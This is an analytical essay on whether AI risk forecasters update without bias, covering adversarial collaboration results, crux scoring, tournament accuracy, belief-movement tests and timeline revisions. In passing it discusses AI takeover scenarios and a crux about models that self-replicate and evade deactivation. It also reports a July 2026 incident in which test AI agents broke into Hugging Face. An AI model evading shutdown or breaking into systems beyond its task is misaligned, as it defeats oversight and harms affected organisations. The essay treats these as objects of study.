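The sceptics read *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's series of essays on why AI may decide humanity's future. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Members of opposite groups met for video calls every two weeks, had to summarise each other's views, and argued on a private forum. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, while the median concerned participant put in 31.

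| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Existential catastrophe here meant only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion. An AI takeover that was permanent but left billions of people alive would not count, although it would under Ord's definition. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they decided a takeover was more likely to leave survivors.

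The median sceptic barely moved after 80 hours, which is a serious test of the idea that outsiders would worry if they knew the arguments. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments for both views, and each group's account of its opponents' case resembled what the opponents said themselves. Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain why these particular people disagreed. But the institute had picked the sceptics from people who had already spent months in a tournament about existential risk and remained unworried. A sceptic who was easily persuaded by the arguments would probably not have qualified. The result therefore doesn't show how 80 hours would affect a typical machine-learning researcher who has never thought about the subject.

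The concerned group changed its estimates more, but mostly not because of the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after GPT-4 came out that March. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

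These changes fit poorly with the charge of motivated reasoning, which predicts that alarming news will move people more than reassuring news. In spring 2023, the concerned group saw striking jumps in both AI's abilities and official concern, and on balance its members became less worried. A critic could answer that they had reason to welcome this reassurance. News that governments had started to listen suggests that warning people works, and it moved the most pessimistic members towards the middling estimates at which safety work looks most worthwhile. Six people are too few to separate the two readings, but this group didn't treat every development as another reason for alarm.

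Opponents also often fail to persuade each other on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about adversarial collaborations in general. About 34% reported a change in somebody's beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new data, whereas the AI groups had little to exchange except arguments.

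### What would change their minds?

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change a person's estimate. A useful crux had to resolve by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored a crux by how much uncertainty its answer would remove, on average. Their score amounts to this:

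uncertainty at probability *p*: H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

value of the question = H(*p*) − [*c* × H(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × H(*p*₀)]

Here *p* is the person's current estimate of catastrophe and *c* is the chance they give to the event in the question. *p*₁ is what their estimate would become if the event happened, and *p*₀ is what it would become if it didn't. H is largest when an estimate is 50% and zero when the person is certain. Dividing the value by H(*p*) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove, which is 100% if the answer would leave them certain.

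A forecaster might put the risk at 20% and see a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. They would raise their risk estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty, which made this one of the better questions. When each participant could pick their own best question, the typical reduction was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

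The institute separately scored questions by whether they would bring two people's views closer together. The top-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median pair for this question was two people with the aliases Blake and Yael.

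| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The institute weighted the two outcomes using the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives a 22% chance that evaluators reach the conclusion. The expected gap afterwards is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Resolving the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks would, on average, bring this pair about one point closer. The reduction is 5.35% on the logarithmic scale that the institute used to measure disagreement.

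Most of that convergence would come from the evidence not appearing by 2030, in which case Yael's estimate would fall slightly and Blake's would stay the same. If the evidence does appear, the two would end up further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by nearly eight percentage points and Blake's by 0.02. Blake was less responsive than some other sceptics. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the evidence only a 1% chance of appearing.

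The rules of probability guarantee that this figure will be low for most questions, so the 5% doesn't show that the participants were stubborn. A consistent forecaster can't expect to change their forecast in a particular direction, because they would already have changed it. If we use Yael's own 31.5% instead of the blended 22%, the expected gap doesn't shrink at all. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% also can't give more than a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. We should expect a low score when people who disagree about 2100 ask what they could learn by 2030.

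Several popular questions scored zero for the median member of both groups, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before AI systems are released. Many arguments about AI risk therefore focus on questions whose answers neither side, on reflection, thinks would change its mind.

All these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events, and there are signs that they didn't. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents of increasing size would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, lower than the answer for a future without such incidents. Concerned participants also expected policy changes to have little effect on their estimates, but several then lowered them that same spring because of policy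 attention.

### Waiting for one's peers

Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was about the opinions of people like themselves. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would move to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Ngo and Shah) would say their estimates had halved. If so, the median concerned participant would drop from about 25% to 6%.

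Each group gave much less weight to the other's authorities than to its own. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question would have been unmoved if the alignment researchers had changed their minds. One said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would have given some weight to superforecasters, though less than to its own side. On this measure the sceptics were the more insular group, the opposite of what critics of longtermism would expect.

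This could be deference, with each group waiting for its leaders to change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers' future views as evidence. On that reasoning, if people who think like them have become much less worried by 2030, those people have probably seen something that would reassure the participants too.

The size of the change supports this reading. Someone who copied the researchers would halve their own estimate when the researchers halved theirs. The median concerned participant expected to cut their estimate to about a quarter of its original value, as though the researchers' change of mind would be a sign of larger good news. However, these were ten-minute forecasts, and at least one participant expected to halve theirs exactly, from 30% to 15%.

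Even innocent trust of this kind can let an error persist. If everyone in a group takes the others' unchanged views as a sign that no important evidence has appeared, each member has a reason to keep their own. The same applies to the superforecasters.

### Which outcome needs explaining?

Many of the disagreements had little to do with AI. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, that complicated theories about the future usually fail, and that many things would have to go wrong before everyone died. The concerned group thought that species rarely do well after a more intelligent one arrives, and gave the example of large mammals, which fared badly on most continents when humans appeared. They considered humanity carrying on beside smarter machines to be the extraordinary claim.

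A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". A default-success forecaster lists what would have to go wrong. If four things must all go wrong and each has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A default-failure forecaster lists what would have to go right. If three things must all go right and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Neither forecaster in this example gives an extreme probability for any single step, but their answers are close to the two groups' medians.

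At least one of the two lists must be incomplete. If 0.16% is correct, the forecaster who expects failure by default must have left out many routes to safety, and if 27% is correct, the other forecaster must have left out many routes to disaster. Forecasters won't find these omissions by arguing about the steps one at a time, which may be why so much discussion achieved so little.

The groups also trusted different evidence. Sceptics wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things, while a theory would have greatly reassured the concerned group. If most careful people agreed by 2030 that somebody had a solution to alignment that should work in principle, the median concerned participant's risk forecast would fall to 2%, and the median sceptic's would not change.

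If these habits of mind came before any opinion about AI, longtermist communities may select for them and not only for alarm about AI. Longtermism rests on long chains of abstract argument, so a community built around it will attract people who trust such arguments. Many of them will then accept the argument that AI leads to catastrophe, even if nobody recruits them for that purpose. Their estimates are inflated only if they trust such arguments about AI more than they should. The study couldn't test that, and Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why the two groups differ. They mention knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes.

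### Nearly agreeing about the year 3000

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer time, so the institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of the following within the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When it happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
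|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians don't have to add up.)

The totals are surprisingly close, and the groups differ mainly about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. But they also expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and often a decision not to deploy such AI widely.

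The groups agree partly because the question is broad. The table includes outcomes in which people survive but are miserable, and the groups had never disagreed much about those. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that greatly lowers well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. But the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. So the concerned group was far more worried than the sceptics about the kind of outcome that matters most to longtermists, but not about everything AI might do.

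The two groups also disagreed when the question did not require human extinction. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and people who have no idea may choose something like 30% because it sounds suitably uncertain. The figure is still hard to reconcile with the view that only longtermists take AI seriously as a long-run danger. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as they would to a 25% chance.

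The timing matters a lot for priorities, however. A catastrophe in 2400 would destroy almost as much of the long-run future as one in 2060, so *V*, the value at stake in the formula *p* × *f* × *V*, hardly changes. A later date does lower *f*, the share of the risk that work done now could remove. A researcher in the 2020s can plausibly influence machines that take over in 2045, but can do much less about machines that take over in 2450, after twenty generations of other people have had a chance to work on the problem.

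The answers to the tournament's questions about money are consistent with this. Superforecasters favoured AI for extra money and for the time of 100 new researchers. In the closing survey, the institute also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. They put nuclear war first and AI second, in line with their forecasts that a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI.

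## Forecasts that have come due and views that have changed

If insiders worry more because they know more, they should do better than outsiders on questions about AI that now have answers, and outsiders' views should move towards theirs over time. Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have resolved, though nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. Several well-known forecasters have also published enough estimates to show how their views change.

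### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. Three of the four AI questions were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

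| What happened | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

If you started with even odds on which group understood the pace of AI better, the Olympiad result alone should move you to nearly 4 to 1 in favour of the experts. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that counts one surprise several times, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results.

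Experts on climate technology also expected faster change than superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from the enthusiasm specialists often have for their own technology, which happened to match AI's fast progress.

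Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Worried participants should have scored worse if they were careless forecasters, or better if they were better informed in general. The result supports neither idea, but it is only weak evidence against them, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued.

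### Later scorecards

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people predicted AI scores on tests such as MATH. AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress, and superforecasters missed by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

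Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked a newer set of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had been somewhat closer. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

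Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Five months later, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

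Todd chose which forecasts to review, and someone who wants to show that AI wasn't overhyped has a reason to pick ones that underestimated progress. But he also included his own forecast of AI companies' revenue, which may prove too high. His conclusion agrees with the results of the two contests, whose organisers chose their questions in advance. Insiders underestimated how fast AI would improve, whereas we'd expect them to have overestimated it if their commitment to AI work had inflated their forecasts.

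### From capability to danger

A risk estimate combines the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe with the chance that it then causes one. The scored forecasts cover only the first. In *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that he had put the chance of advanced, agent-like AI by 2070 at 65% and the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 5%. These figures imply that learning for certain that such AI would arrive should have raised his estimate of catastrophe only to about 8%. By the same reasoning, Ord's estimate would rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5.

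Anyone could have predicted most of the test scores by extending a line on a chart, with no opinion about whether machines would turn against people. People who forecast AI's progress correctly could deserve extra trust about its dangers if both forecasts came from one theory. Sceptics who expected slow progress need to raise their estimates, but the scores don't count against those who expected progress to be fast and safe.

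Surviving the next few years won't settle the matter either. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 0.02% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.0001%. If humanity survives to 2031, someone who trusted both groups equally should lower their trust in the experts from 50% to 49.995%.

The next tournament questions resolve in 2030, and some are again about capability. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, so a yes would be strong evidence for the experts' views on timelines but almost none for their views on danger.

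### How an honest estimate moves

Changes of mind also provide evidence about bias, even when no one knows the true risk. An unbiased forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If you expect your estimate next year to be 15% on average, it should be 15% now.

Carlsmith points out that the direction of a change can still be predictable. In an example he borrows from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, you are in a boat and think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there's a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead, there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you'll find no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that you'll see the sign and drop it to zero, so the average is still 8%.

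Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position. They should expect to become a little more worried as AGI approaches, then less worried if it turns out well. A community whose estimates rise during years of fast progress may therefore be reasoning properly if the rise is small enough, such as from 8% to 10%. A rise from 8% to 50% because the sign failed to appear would be too large.

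The same rule limits how likely you can consider a large change, so you can't think your estimate is more than 50% likely to ever double. Carlsmith applies this to Thorstad, who once suggested a risk of one in five million and later called even that too generous. Someone who held that estimate could give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raised it above 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

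### Carlsmith's own revision

Carlsmith published his 5% estimate in 2021 and had raised it to over 10% by the following year. A doubling is unremarkable under the rule, but he attributes the change to a mistake rather than to new information. Soon after publishing, he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and expected that he would be much more than 8% scared.

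Carlsmith thinks many people explicitly believe AI will get much better but don't take this seriously at a gut level until they see it, so each impressive new model frightens them even if they had predicted it. If he is right, estimates made in advance tend to be too low, and a community that keeps becoming more worried is correcting an old error.

That depends on whether fear felt up close is a good guide to danger. Carlsmith concedes that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash just because they know they'll panic on the plane. He trusts his future self more than he would trust that panic because his future self will have seen more evidence. A critic could answer that Carlsmith's idea of how he would feel came partly from years among people who were frightened of AI, including a period at FHI and his work for Open Philanthropy. But he describes resisting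 that fear for a long time. He found the arguments convincing but still instinctively expected the world to stay normal, and he once took this as a reason to doubt them.

His revision is therefore hard to use as evidence for either side. It didn't follow any published discovery about the danger of AI, so it can't show that insiders respond well to facts. But he made it because he noticed an inconsistency in his own figures, which is a legitimate reason to change them.

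### Too much movement

Economists have a way to test whether people change their minds too much or too little. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep learning should, on average, become more certain. They define two quantities for a person whose probability is *p*:

movement = the sum of (new *p* − old *p*)² over every change

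uncertainty reduction = *p*(1 − *p*) at the start − *p*(1 − *p*) at the end

For an unbiased forecaster, movement (the squared change in a forecast) equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. If your forecast is 10%, and tomorrow's news is equally likely to move it to 20% or to zero, the change will be 0.1 either way, so your movement will be 0.1² = 0.01. Your uncertainty is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Afterwards it will be either 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 or 0, which averages 0.08, so the expected reduction is also 0.01.

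Suppose an insider's risk estimate goes 10%, 20%, 10%, 20%, 10%. Each of the four changes adds 0.01, so the movement is 0.04. The uncertainty reduction is 0, because the insider finishes at 10%, as uncertain as before.

One such path proves nothing, because the two quantities have to match only on average. An unbiased forecaster who starts at 10% can expect a total movement of 0.09 by the time the question is settled, and 0.04 is well within that. That forecaster's total has less than a 5% chance of ever reaching 1.8, but an insider whose forecast moved ten percentage points at a time would need 180 changes to reach it.

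Many such paths would be stronger evidence. Augenblick and Rabin suggest applying their averaged test only when the movement in the data adds up to at least 3, which would take 75 people with this path. Those people would also have to react to different news. If all 75 became alarmed at the same new model and calmed down after the same speech, they would supply little more evidence than one person.

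The test can also miss the bias that critics allege. For each change, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2 × old *p* − 1) × (old *p* − new *p*). This is 0.8 times any rise in the estimate for people who start at 10%, and −0.8 times the rise for people who start at 90%. If a bias towards alarm pushed both groups up by two percentage points, the first would show too much movement and the second too little, and the effects would cancel in a pooled sample with equal numbers from each group. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one answer.

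If AI has advanced faster than nearly everybody expected, even unbiased forecasters should have raised their risk estimates, so a rise in the average estimate isn't enough to show bias. AI has had only one history, and to tell bias from a reasonable response to surprise, we would need to see how forecasters responded to many separate surprises, some alarming and some reassuring.

People outside AI also fail the test. Among more than 3,000 forecasters of geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement in forecasts was about 20% greater than it should have been. AI insiders who changed their minds 20% too much would therefore be no more excitable than ordinary forecasters.

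*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) adds that people generally overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The results come from a controlled experiment and from betting and financial markets. If this applies to AI, people who follow the news closely will make too much of each new demonstration but may still respond too little to a major result. Nobody seems to have applied either idea to a large set of AI risk estimates, and few people have published enough estimates to allow it.

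### Timelines that went both ways

Insiders publish timelines more regularly than risk estimates. The best-documented case is the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo had been among the people named most often in Clarke's survey of whom people defer to on timelines, so his changes of mind may affect many others.

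Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their timelines back during 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared their scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

The next changes moved forecasts earlier instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Most of the reasons given were measurements, such as newly tested models continuing a fast trend. A more subjective reason was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an automated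 coder would need to handle tasks that take a person about three years, and he cut this to one year.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly due to help from AI.

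This zigzag doesn't by itself show bias. Augenblick and Rabin show that you can't apply their test to the expected value of an open-ended quantity, such as a date, without knowing how uncertain the person was. An 18-month change is large for someone who was sure of the date to within a year, but small for someone who thought their estimate could be wrong by decades. A series of probabilities for one fixed date, such as the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028, would be easier to judge.

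Other forecasters changed their views similarly. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the same milestone. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the crowd on the prediction site Metaculus all moved their dates later, and only Todd moved to an earlier date. Everybody who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

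The forecasts may have moved together because of shared evidence or because of deference, and we can't tell which from the timelines alone. The forecaster who compiled the record for FutureSearch admitted having a feeling about which way the next update would go. An unbiased forecaster who expects, on average, to end up with an earlier date should adopt that date immediately.

The changes in 2025 count against a strong form of motivated reasoning. Kokotajlo and Lifland had tied their best-known work to a specific year, then told readers that events were moving more slowly than it had forecast. But they would have much more to lose by concluding that AGI would be safe. Moving AGI back by a year or two hardly threatens the case for AI safety work, and may strengthen it by giving the work more time to succeed.

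### A panel that answers again

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and uses it to survey the same people repeatedly. Its experts include leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, so they aren't a sample of longtermists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, participants estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards rank as level 7, electricity as level 8, agriculture as level 9 and the rise of humans as level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average levels each group expected:

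| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two halved. We would expect this if the experts had understood AI's importance sooner and the superforecasters were catching up. The superforecasters might also have deferred to the experts, whose earlier answers the institute had published. But membership in a community of AI safety researchers is unlikely to explain the change, since most superforecasters don't belong to one.

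People can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be dangerous. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

The panel's next wave is more useful for assessing forecasts of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The survey asked respondents to assume either slow or rapid progress by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) later reported the experts' estimates without either assumption.

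| Experts' median chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts' estimate for 2100 doubles from 5% to 10% when they assume rapid progress. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 12% for a catastrophe of the same size, without assuming any particular pace of progress. The panel's estimate was lower even though AI had advanced faster than expected in the four years between, and even when its experts assumed this would continue. The difference probably arises because the tournament recruited people who study threats to humanity, many with ties to EA, while LEAP recruited more widely. This is consistent with a selection effect, but it doesn't show which group is more accurate.

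The groups were also closer on smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters evidently thought AI could do serious harm, but in the tournament most of them doubted that it would kill everyone.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and critics on the EA Forum objected to the question. One of their two objections was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, so somebody who expected less had no suitable option. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the survey's authors replied that participants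 only had to consider which scenario would fit best, and that other questions covered more extreme outcomes. Some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The second objection was more serious. The institute had reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the two can differ greatly. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap and a 49% chance of stagnation expects either nearly everybody on the panel to choose "rapid" or nearly nobody, rather than 51%. After the critics, including titotal, pressed the point, the institute changed its wording to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

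The correction doesn't affect the rise in expected importance, which came from a separate question. But it does mean that combining the 23% with the catastrophe estimates in the table wouldn't give a valid overall risk. The first objection also matters for those estimates, because people who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had to imagine more than they thought likely before answering.

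### After the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI safety researchers had long warned about this kind of event, so it would be useful to know how much it changed people's risk estimates. But LEAP's risk survey had closed on June 10, and no survey seems to have asked the same people for an estimate before and after the break-in.

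Individual statements are harder to interpret. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". Christiano was one of the five researchers whose reassurance would have mattered most to the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration. "Now" suggests he had become more worried, at least about the near term, but "meaningful" could describe 2% or 30%. AI's abilities had also grown quickly that year, so the incident may not be the reason.

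Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Harford mocks the habit of making up a number when a question has too many parts to think through. A single estimate also can't show how someone responds to evidence, because we would need an earlier estimate of the same thing to see whether they had revised it.

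AI models may eventually provide a more regular record of forecasts. On September 10, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models about a catastrophe like the one in LEAP's survey, and their median forecasts were 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The human experts had said 2% and 5% before the break-in. The difference can't be attributed to the break-in, because the forecasters were different and the models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute plans to keep asking, but it will replace the models as better ones appear, so future changes in the forecasts will reflect both new events and new models.

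How much the break-in should have changed someone's estimate of AI risk depends on how much more likely they thought such an incident was if the risk is high than if it is low. Someone who gave it a 90% chance of happening by now if the risk is high, and a 60% chance if it is low, should multiply their odds of high risk by 1.5. With chances of 90% and 10%, they should multiply those odds by nine. Insiders who had expected incidents in either case should therefore have changed their estimates less than sceptics who thought only a dangerous technology would produce them. A long-time worrier who became far more worried would be in the position Carlsmith describes, surprised by something they had said they expected.

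### Good news and bad news

An unbiased forecaster who would become more worried after an incident must become less worried when none occurs. If you put the risk at 10%, see an even chance of a serious incident this year, and would go to 13% if one happened, you have to drop to 7% if none does. Critics could fairly ask insiders who raised their estimates in 2026 whether they had lowered them in quieter years.

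Not everyone accepts this principle. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". He objects that evidence doesn't work that way. Some theories of AI risk predict that everything will look fine until shortly before a disaster, so under those theories a quiet year is only weak reassurance. But an alarming year should then also count for less, since those theories didn't predict many warnings.

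The few recorded changes of view reflect better on insiders. Six of the 11 concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their risk estimates and none raised them, and the *AI 2027* forecasters lengthened their timelines when progress seemed slow. But Carlsmith raised his estimate and, less clearly, so did Christiano. These cases suggest that at least some insiders respond to reassuring news, but they are too few and too varied to show whether insiders respond to it as readily as to bad news.

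Published changes of mind are also a biased sample. Suppose 50 insiders become more worried and 50 become less worried, but 40% of the first group say so publicly and only 10% of the second do. Readers will see 20 increases and 5 decreases, and conclude that four out of five insiders who changed their minds became more worried. The bias could also favor decreases, since a famous pessimist who became less worried would attract a lot of attention.

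Surveying the same people again reduces this problem, though some can still drop out. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's future importance in both LEAP surveys, 15% raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. The named forecasters who published new timelines in early 2026 all moved in the same direction.
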